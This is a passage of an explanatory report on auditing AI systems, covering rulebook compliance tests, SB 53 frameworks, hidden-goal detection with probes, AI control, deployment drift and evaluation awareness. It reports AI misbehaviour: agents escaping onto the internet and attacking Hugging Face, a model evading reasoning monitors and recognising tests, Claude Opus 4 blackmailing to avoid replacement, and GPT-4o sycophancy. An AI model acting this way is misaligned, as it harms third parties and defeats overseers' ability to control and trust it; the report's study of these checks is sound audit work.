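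Mukundan and colleagues add that a transparent calculation may leave the real explanation open. Let o stand for what the records show and z for a hidden cause. Any account of how the two are related has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where p(o) describes the records and q(z | o) is the assumed chance of each cause given those records. Changing q changes the explanation but leaves p(o) exactly as it was, so the records can't show which q is right. Suppose 100 applicants have each missed two payments. Perhaps 80 of them lost a job and 20 were careless, or perhaps it was the other way round. The scorecard would deduct the same points and might predict defaults equally well in both cases. The bank can truthfully tell an applicant that missed payments lowered her score, but it can't conclude from the score that she is unreliable. That is a question of construct validity, and more data of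 the same kind would not settle it.

Others think that validated performance and a chance to challenge the decision matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. Mukundan and colleagues want evidence for each claim about a person, and a review in which people do not have to prove a hidden trait such as diligence. It seems sensible for overseers to put performance and the chance to challenge decisions first, because models' stated reasons are often incomplete. If loan officers catch more errors without seeing the assistant's reasons, the bank should probably stop showing the reasons.

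Explanations for the person affected are harder to give up. A refused applicant can't tell from a system's good average accuracy whether the bank mixed up her file with someone else's, and she can't argue against a reason she has never heard. This is why the Court of Justice tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision.

The bank could test whether applicants can contest a refusal much as it tests its officers. It could recruit 100 volunteers, put a mistake in each volunteer's test file, such as a repaid loan listed as unpaid, and send them refusal letters. If 70 of them spotted the mistake but only 20 got the decision reversed, the bank would need to fix its appeals process before rewriting its letters.

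## Do AI models keep to what their developers promise about them?

The company that builds the benefits chatbot can't inspect the language model inside it, so it has to rely partly on what the model's developer has promised. Some promises are rules of conduct, which describe how the model should treat the people who use it. Others are safety frameworks, which describe how the developer will handle severe risks, such as a model that can carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. An auditor can test whether the model follows the rules of conduct by sending it requests and reading the answers. It is harder to check whether the developer follows its safety framework, because much of the promised work happens inside the developer's own company.

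### Testing a model against its own rulebook

OpenAI publishes rules of conduct for its models in the Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in Claude's constitution. The Model Spec includes both firm prohibitions, such as a ban on extremist content, and guidance on tone, such as being "rationally optimistic". GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models commits its signatories to describe how they intend a model to behave.

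A description doesn't guarantee the behaviour. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec, and OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, mention this case as a reason for outside audits. They propose a minimum standard: a model should satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. They tested this in five steps:

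1. They split each rulebook into separate statements.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, invented situations in which a statement would matter and wrote requests to fit them. For the statement about optimism, one situation was a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
3. A judging model scored the trial runs from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 20 requests per statement, spread evenly over the scores so as to draw out both good and bad answers, and checked a small sample by hand.
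4. The model under test answered every request.
5. A judge read the statement, some examples of good and bad answers, and the new answer, and decided whether the answer complied. For the main result, the judge came from the same developer as the model under test.

The study covered 16 models from six developers. Three of the developers had a document that the researchers counted as a rulebook.

| Rulebook | Statements | Requests | Answers judged compliant |
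|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude's constitution | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google, Sparrow rules | 23 | 460 | 64.0% |

Google's score is the lowest but also the weakest evidence of a broken promise. The rules come from a 2022 paper about Sparrow, a research chatbot, and the models tested belonged to the later Gemini family. It isn't clear that Google ever promised Gemini would follow them.

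The percentages don't estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests to produce some violations. The averages also count every statement equally, so a long-winded refusal lowers a model's score as much as a manipulative answer does. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some important statements, such as those on political manipulation and regulated advice. An auditor would learn more from the scores for individual statements than from the averages.

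Using the developer's own model as the judge makes it harder for the developer to dismiss a bad result as an outsider's misreading. A good result is less informative, because a model that misinterprets a rule may break it when answering and then fail to detect the violation when judging.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI updates its Model Spec often, so the scores don't describe current products. But anyone with access to a current model and its current rulebook can repeat the five steps. The auditor should record the version of both, because a model may fail a rule that its developer added after training it, or pass one that the developer has since dropped.

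### How wrong is the automated judge?

Some statements are easy to judge. The Model Spec asks for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. In one example, every judge agreed that GPT-4.1 complied and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not. Ahmed and colleagues read the answers and agreed, because many of Claude's refusals were long and contained commentary a user could find judgemental.

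Most models scored badly on the statement about preventing imminent harm. It requires a model to try to prevent harm in a dangerous situation, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The researchers read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had applied this poor wording strictly, marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which a bystander with an unconscious person would need.

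An auditor can correct for a judge's mistakes if people have checked a sample of its verdicts. Two figures are needed. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of compliant answers that it leaves alone. If v is the true violation rate, the judge flags

observed rate = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for v gives

v = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

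Epidemiologists correct for the errors of an imperfect screening test when they estimate how common a disease is, and the same correction works for a judge that flags violations in a chatbot's answers. Suppose the judge flags 10 per cent of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true violation rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the judge flags about 53 of the 59 real violations and 47 of the 941 compliant answers, so almost half of its flags are wrong.

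The corrected violation rate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the figure of 0.95 comes from 200 answers people had judged compliant, of which the model flagged 10. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that specificity is about 0.91 to 0.97, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 per cent. If violations are rare, an auditor should spend much of the labelling budget on compliant answers, because false alarms come from those.

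Judges with different error rates can also give two equally compliant models different scores. If two models each break their rules in 16 per cent of answers, and their judges both have a sensitivity of 0.90 but specificities of 0.95 and 0.75, the models will score about 81 and 65 per cent. That difference is close to the gap between Anthropic and Google. Judge error probably doesn't explain that whole gap, because the scores changed little when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges from different developers. But the three judges could share a bias, and Ahmed and colleagues give no sensitivity or specificity for any of them in the main text.

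The correction also depends on somebody knowing which answers really are violations. People could disagree about the CPR answers, because someone who reads the rule literally would agree with the judges, while someone who goes by its purpose would overrule them. A formula can't settle that question, so the developer needs to do it by rewriting the rule.

Human labels are often less reliable than they seem. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language research that found vague instructions and inconsistent or missing definitions of the criteria. They also cite evidence that an automated judge's correlation with human ratings can look artificially high when the people were unsure of their own ratings. Language models also often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, which is a serious fault in a judge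 meant to apply a particular rulebook.

Researchers often don't report how well raters agree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of rater agreement that corrected for chance. Uncorrected agreement can mislead when most answers comply, because two raters who each approve 90 per cent of answers at random will agree 82 per cent of the time. Caban picked the papers by hand to cover the main kinds of failure, so the count isn't an estimate for the whole field. For scoring that decides compliance, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, though this is not an established standard. On that measure, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

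If the test requests are bad, the results are unreliable even when the judges agree perfectly. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven, including a set of airline booking tasks of which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent. Flaws at different stages also compound. If writing the tasks preserves 70 per cent of what a test should measure, simulating the users 80 per cent and judging the answers 75 per cent, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 per cent remains. Caban presents this as a rough model, and the three numbers would be hard to measure in practice. It applies to SpecEval in one respect, because GPT-4.1 wrote the test requests for all three rulebooks, and any blind spot it had would affect every developer's score.

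### What California requires companies to publish

Rules of conduct are mostly voluntary, but some US states now legally require safety frameworks for severe risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and defines a separate class of large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

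According to the law firm ZwillGen, a large developer's framework must cover how the company assesses its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, secures its systems and governs itself. The company chooses the content itself, but it must review the framework every year and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies. Some companies published such policies before they had to, and Anthropic describes much of its SB 53 framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

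Different people see different parts of the evidence.

| Evidence | Who sees it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | Whether it covers the required subjects |
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | Everyone, minus permitted redactions | Whether it appeared before release and contains what the framework promised |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | Whether they match the framework |
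| Reports of serious safety incidents | The same office | Whether they are consistent with the company's public statements |
| Test logs and the model itself | The company, and any evaluators it invites | Whether the tests took place and support the conclusions |

The redactions can protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These are good reasons for secrecy, but the redactions tend to cover the details an outside expert would need most.

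*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the law. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence. It also gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The aim is to gather evidence now without fixing rules that may soon be obsolete. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which readers may want to consider when weighing the report's approval of this approach.

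Critics doubt that anyone verifies whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law makes developers disclose their intentions, but that managing catastrophic risk would require verified compliance. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but the governor vetoed it.

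Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree with the critics that California should not stop at SB 53. They treat it as a first step and write that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### When the wording decides whether anyone can tell

The Carnegie report leaves some choices to California, including how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters because a company has to follow the rules it writes, and a vague rule is very hard to break. The promises in this table are invented.

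| Promise | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| "Before release we will publish a risk tier from 1 to 3 for each category of risk" | A published report with no tier |
| "Specialists will spend at least 200 hours testing each model's ability to carry out cyberattacks" | The company's records, if an auditor can see them |
| "We will apply safeguards proportionate to the risk" | Nothing, until somebody defines "proportionate" |
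| "We will not release a model that has hidden goals" | A hidden goal that somebody happens to discover |

A company takes on more legal risk by making precise promises than by making only promises like the third, which it can hardly be caught breaking. Paul and Nandy's pass mark for robustness had the same weakness, since a provider could lower it by claiming less. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring every framework to name, for each promise, the record that would show whether the company had kept that promise.

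*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports a dispute over an accusation that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made against OpenAI. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign the model a tier for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the published reports on these releases contained no tiers.

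OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. It described the older policy as the foundation of its approach, and the new framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, which makes this a much better test case than a promise of "proportionate" safeguards. It is harder to say what their absence proves, because OpenAI may have assigned tiers and kept them private. A court might therefore have to decide whether the framework promised publication or only assessment. OpenAI's answer seems weakest on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

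The fine would be small in any case, and bad publicity would probably cost the developer more. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a court counted three releases as three violations, the maximum would be $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law.

California has also sued OpenAI over promises about how it tests models before release. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to toughen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in November under unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

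The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies. It describes an attack that involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, which OpenAI learned of only when Hugging Face got in touch. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. OpenAI also said that it takes such misbehaviour seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

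An auditor could not have checked these promises by testing only OpenAI's released models, because the promises concern how the company runs its experiments. The auditor would have needed network logs, alerts and records of who was on duty. The complaint suggests that even a state can have trouble getting this evidence. It describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

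### Why good behaviour can't prove that a hidden goal is absent

Even access to every record would not be enough to check the last promise in the table above. Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly want evidence for claims of this kind, such as that a model has no hidden objectives, and that tests of behaviour can't supply it.

The argument starts from a difference between showing that something is there and showing that it isn't. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into that server, and a single success proves it. Now suppose that one model has no hidden goal, and that another has one but acts on it only outside tests, which requires evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises when somebody is testing it. Both give the same answers in every test. The test record therefore can't show which model the auditor has, however long it gets. Seth and Sankarapu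 sort claims accordingly:

| Claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The "sufficient" rating for behaviour tests in the table's first row is right for stated changes such as typing errors, but not for attackers who adapt. The table also has no row for showing that a model lacks a capability, which safety frameworks often need to do. For example, a developer that places a model in its lowest tier for cyber risk is claiming that the model can't do certain things. Failed attempts support that claim only if the testers were skilled and the model performed as well as it could. In their text, however,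 Seth and Sankarapu include limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that behaviour tests can't verify.

Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim. A fragile assurance may still be true. They also rated governance frameworks by whether independent evaluators can get the access that each framework's evidence requires. They gave SB 53 the worst of three ratings because they think its claims about catastrophic risk require access to the model's internals that outside evaluators don't routinely have. They rated Singapore's AI Verify highest, since most of what it tests is visible in a model's outputs. They acknowledge that the ratings rest partly on their judgement of what an evaluator ought to be able to obtain.

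The argument is strictly true only of a model that hides its goal perfectly. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden goal, and q the chance that a model with such a goal would pass all the tests. If a model without one always passes, the probability of a hidden goal after a pass is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent probability that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes a behaviour test. If a model with a hidden goal conceals it perfectly, it also always passes, and a pass leaves the probability at 10 per cent. If it would pass only 60 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability to 6.3 per cent. Passing a behaviour test is therefore some evidence against a hidden goal when concealment is imperfect. But nobody knows how often a model with a hidden goal would pass, and that rate probably rises as models get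 better at recognising tests.

### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu would add three kinds of evidence from the model's internals. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deceptive answers. Activation patching alters part of that activity to find which components cause a behaviour. Comparing the model before and after safety training can show whether that training produced the pattern.

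Probes have had impressive results. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios of concealment and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. In another, an internal signal associated with refusing a request could drop sharply late in a model's reasoning, just before the answer. The output alone would not have revealed this drop. In a third, teams competed to find an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. Teams with interpretability tools did considerably better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the tools may explain only part of the difference.

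A false alarm rate of 1 per cent can also produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 per cent of them will flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten will be correct. The probe could help an investigator decide what to read first, but its flags alone couldn't establish that a model had been deceptive.

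Probes also have more basic problems. Researchers train them on known examples of deception, so a probe might miss an unfamiliar kind of hidden goal, which could leave a different pattern. A model's computation can span many components, so a probe may find a pattern that has little to do with the behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu also report that sparse autoencoders, a once-favoured method for breaking a model's activity into readable features, have done worse than simple probes on practical tasks. A developer might even train a model to score well on a known probe.

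Independent evaluators also seldom get the access that the successful studies needed, which included the model's weights (its learned numbers), its internal activity and suitable test data. Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which an evaluator reproduces the developer's results inside secure hardware, so that the weights never leave it. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, the developer and evaluator would agree on a fixed amount of computing, and the evaluator would publish the verdict whatever it was. They think this is feasible today for probes, and for patching on smaller models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Secure hardware cannot yet handle full patching on models of 405 billion parameters or more.

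The trial would also not settle Seth and Sankarapu's own hardest case, the claim that a model has no hidden goal, because it accepts only claims that an evaluator can decide on a set of test cases. Their example of such a claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Evidence from the model's internals could usefully show that the refusal comes from safety training and has an identifiable cause. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if such evidence turns out to be unreliable, governments should ask developers to prove less.

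### Can partial evidence be enough?

Regulators rarely need proof that a system is safe. Aviation authorities approve aircraft without proof that they can't crash, and AI developers could likewise combine many tests into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this works for claims that evaluators can break into testable parts. But they argue that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas nobody can yet define such limits for a frontier model.

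That is a good reason for caution, but partial evidence is still useful. Suppose again that the initial probability of a hidden goal is 10 per cent. A model with one would pass the behaviour tests 60 per cent of the time, a probe 30 per cent of the time and a comparison with its earlier version 50 per cent of the time. If the three checks fail independently, it would pass all of them only 9 per cent of the time, and passing all three would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 1 per cent. If instead any such model that passes the probe also passes the other two checks, the combined pass rate is 30 per cent and the probability falls only to 3.2 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that an auditor should ask whether the checks share a weakness before counting them. Seth and Sankarapu's case for using three kinds of internal evidence rests on similar reasoning.

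Whether 1 or 3 per cent is acceptable depends on what the model will be allowed to do. A chatbot that explains housing benefits and can't change any records could do only limited damage even with a hidden goal, but the same risk would be alarming in a system that runs a power grid. Developers can therefore use another approach, called AI control, in which they assume that the model may be untrustworthy and limit what it can reach, with monitoring and human approval for risky actions. An auditor can test those limits directly by having specialists, or the model itself, try to get past them. The limits can fail, as OpenAI's did in an incident that harmed Hugging Face. Seth and Sankarapu regard control and evidence from the model's internals as complementary, because control keeps the risk low only while the limits hold.

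## Is the tested system the one that people use?

A test result applies to the system the auditor tested, as it was that day, and people may be using something else. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model looked fair in tests and then failed in its live pilot. The benefits chatbot could change more easily, because the software company can edit its instructions, filter or store of rules in an afternoon.

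Before applying a result to the deployed system, an auditor has to check for seven differences:

| What can differ | Example for the benefits chatbot | Record or check that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier updates the language model but keeps its name | An exact version identifier, logged with every answer |
| Instructions | The test copy lacks the instruction to refer unclear cases to staff | Dated copies of the instructions, compared with those in use |
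| Filters | The auditor's connection bypasses the website's safety filter | The same questions, asked again through the public website |
| Settings | The live version reasons for less time, to save money | The settings, logged with every answer |
| Connected data | The rules in the document store have changed since the test | A list of the documents and their versions at the time of the test |
| Users | Testers write full sentences, but residents send fragments from their phones | A random sample of real conversations, compared with the test cases |
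| Human steps | An adviser checks every refusal during the test, but skims them in a busy week | Review times and the share of refusals overturned in ordinary weeks |

Software can keep most of these records automatically. Documenting the users and the human steps takes more work, because somebody has to read real conversations and watch staff on an ordinary day.

### Election answers through a developer interface

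A developer interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests straight to a model. A chatbot's own app or website may add instructions, filters and election safeguards that the API lacks. Researchers like the API because they can send thousands of questions through it.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The nonprofit judged that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of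 ChatGPT's.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Other companies have made the same objection. When AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots before state elections in Germany, Google replied that nobody could have reproduced the results in Gemini's app or browser version (AlgorithmWatch, *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*). Fortune (2024) reported that Meta called an American test "meaningless" because it did not mirror what users experience.

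Careful testers concede that the system they test may differ from the one people use. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put election questions to six models in June and found that 29 per cent of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. They reached five of the models through developer interfaces. To get closer to ordinary use, they switched on web search and set each query's location to the relevant state, but they warn that a voter might still see different answers. They also sent every question without an account, memory or earlier messages, all of which real users have. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes MIT research on how much these differences matter, though the researchers think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy.

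Testers can find out whether the public version is better by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day. A reason why the two might differ doesn't show that it is. Suppose testers ask each version the same 400 questions. Both get the same 100 wrong, the developer interface alone gets another 30 wrong, and the website alone gets another 8 wrong. The error rate is then 32.5 per cent (130/400) for the developer interface and 27 per cent (108/400) for the website. Anthropic would be right that the safeguards help, but voters would still have a problem, as the testers said. The nonprofit's reply is therefore the right kind of answer, though how far "comparable" can be trusted depends on how closely the questions and dates matched.

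The date of a test matters because the products were changing during the campaign. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now drew on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. An error rate from early October may not describe the ChatGPT that people used on Election Day.

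Test questions can also differ from the ones people ask. The nonprofit's researchers took theirs word for word from Google's most common search suggestions, which is sensible, but people may write to a chatbot differently than they search. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register, but that they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote when the question was about judicial races or ballot measures. A test limited to deadlines and polling places would not cover those requests for help.

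For some claims, the developer interface is the right thing to test. A company that builds a voting guide on Claude would access the model through that interface, perhaps without the consumer safeguards, and would need to know how it performs there.

### A sepsis alarm in an outside hospital

An older case shows that a developer's figures may not hold when the setting and the scoring rule change. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

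*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model detected 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 33 per cent. It would have raised an alarm in 18 per cent of stays, and only 12 per cent of those alarms would have been correct.

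Timing seems to explain part of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted predictions made up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's own figures. Doctors may already know about the sepsis by then. The developer's number could therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence of whether the model gives an early warning, which is what hospitals want from it.

Epic disputed the study, arguing that it left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now recommended training it on each hospital's data before use, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and had made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics as a signal. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but it also means that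 hospitals no longer run identical models. A good result in Michigan would then be weaker evidence about a hospital in Ohio, which would need its own validation.

### A document index that nobody retested

A system's performance can also depart from its test results when the model and the place where it is used stay the same. Paul and Nandy's advisory chatbot looked up its answers in an index of 84,000 documents, which the company rebuilt as the documents changed. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of invented answers from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent on a fixed set of 500 questions. The company did not reassess the chatbot or update the fact sheet that described its performance at launch.

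Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate had stayed the same, two sets of 500 answers would differ this much only about once in 200 comparisons. But the index may not have been the only cause, because the company also edited the prompt templates, the standard text that surrounds each user's question, three times in eight weeks. An engineer could separate the two causes by running the 500 questions with the new index and old templates, then with the old index and new templates.

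Paul and Nandy's remedy uses a hash, a short code calculated from the documents that changes if any of them changes. Their program compares the current hash with the one from the last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ. It detected the first rebuild. However, the hash changes whether someone corrects a comma or deletes a rule, so a company that rebuilds its index every week would have to reassess the system every week. It would take less work to rerun the 500 questions automatically after each rebuild and involve people only if the error rate has risen by more than a preset limit.

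### Which changes should trigger a retest?

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

This definition works badly for index rebuilds. A provider that planned weekly rebuilds from the start can argue that none of them counts, even if errors double. For an unplanned rebuild, the answer depends on whether the change affected compliance, which the provider can't know without retesting, so the definition is little help in deciding when to retest.

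Paul and Nandy examined ETSI TS 104 008, a 2026 specification from a European telecommunications standards body. It sets out a framework for conformity assessment based on continuous auditing, but they report that it defines no triggers specific to language models. It is also not a harmonised standard, so following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

Providers therefore need triggers of their own. Paul and Nandy propose five:

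- a shift in the system's answers over the past 24 hours
- a change in the documents it draws on
- an edit to its prompt templates
- a change to an adapter, a small trained add-on to the model
- a new capability, found by monthly tests

The response depends on how serious the signal is. The mildest signal triggers an automatic rerun of the robustness tests within four hours. A more serious one also requires people to review the risks within 48 hours, and a new capability requires a full conformity assessment. Paul and Nandy set these deadlines themselves, and a small company might struggle to meet them. But with a graded response, a company doesn't have to treat every edit as a new product.

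Their first trigger requires a measure of how far the answers have moved. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the current share of answers of a given kind, q is the share at the time of the assessment, and the sum runs over all the kinds. Paul and Nandy apply it to numerical representations of the text, but a simpler version shows the idea. Suppose that at its assessment the benefits chatbot told 50 per cent of people that they qualified and 30 per cent that they did not, and referred 20 per cent to staff. This week the shares are 40, 45 and 15 per cent:

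D = 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.50) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.20) ≈ 0.05

Identical shares would give 0, and an ordinary week with shares of 49, 31 and 20 per cent gives about 0.0003. A value of 0.05 is therefore worth investigating, but it does not show that the chatbot has got worse, because the city may have tightened its rules or more people with high incomes may be asking. A value of 0 does not rule out new errors either, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

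A company also needs to measure errors directly. It can repeat a fixed set of questions to find out whether the system has changed, since everything else stays the same. It can also check a sample of live answers to see whether the system still suits the people who use it, including new kinds of applicant whom the fixed questions leave out. The company needs to update the fixed set if the benefit rules change, because some of the reference answers will then be wrong.

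The live sample has to be large enough for reviewers to notice a change. The company with the advisory chatbot reviewed 50 of 12,000 answers a day. If live answers went wrong as often as answers to the 500 test questions, reviewers would expect one or two invented answers a day before the rebuilds and three or four afterwards, a difference that is hard to see in daily results. It would be easier to see over two weeks, when they would expect about 22 before and 50 afterwards, but somebody would have to add up the daily results.

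Outsiders can also monitor drift. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily for about four months. A single round of questions can't show when a product changes, and some changes are large. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search replaced its written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, midway through the States United study. The change seemed greater for election questions than for others. Combining answers from January and February into one score would have given an inaccurate picture of both versions.

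Owotogbe and colleagues count changes in live data and in the conditions of use as reasons to retest. A new housing law should therefore prompt a retest even if nobody has changed the software.

### Models that recognise a test

An exact copy of the deployed system may still behave differently if the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety, found that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). OpenAI also reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

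These results may be related, because recognition can make a model look better behaved. Let a be the share of test cases that a model recognises as tests. The rate of violations in the test is then

test rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the cases it recognises as tests and 5 per cent of the others. If it recognises 60 per cent of test cases, the measured rate is 2.6 per cent. If its successor recognises 80 per cent and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.8 per cent. In ordinary use, where neither model suspects a test, both would break the rule 5 per cent of the time. Nobody knows whether this accounts for any of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement, but a developer that reports both less rule-breaking and more recognition of tests should try to separate the two effects.

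Experiments have found large differences of this kind. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email and threatened to replace the models. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of runs in which it stated that it was being tested. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so counting written signs will tend to underestimate how often models recognise tests.

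Testers can make the setting more realistic. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (August 2026) had twelve models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat, partly to make them less likely to behave as if they were being tested. An employee asked for toner cartridges, and the assistant had to choose one of five suppliers. The cheapest charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The assistant's instructions mentioned a regulation on such purchases, and the researchers varied its wording, the fine for breaking it and the pressure from colleagues.

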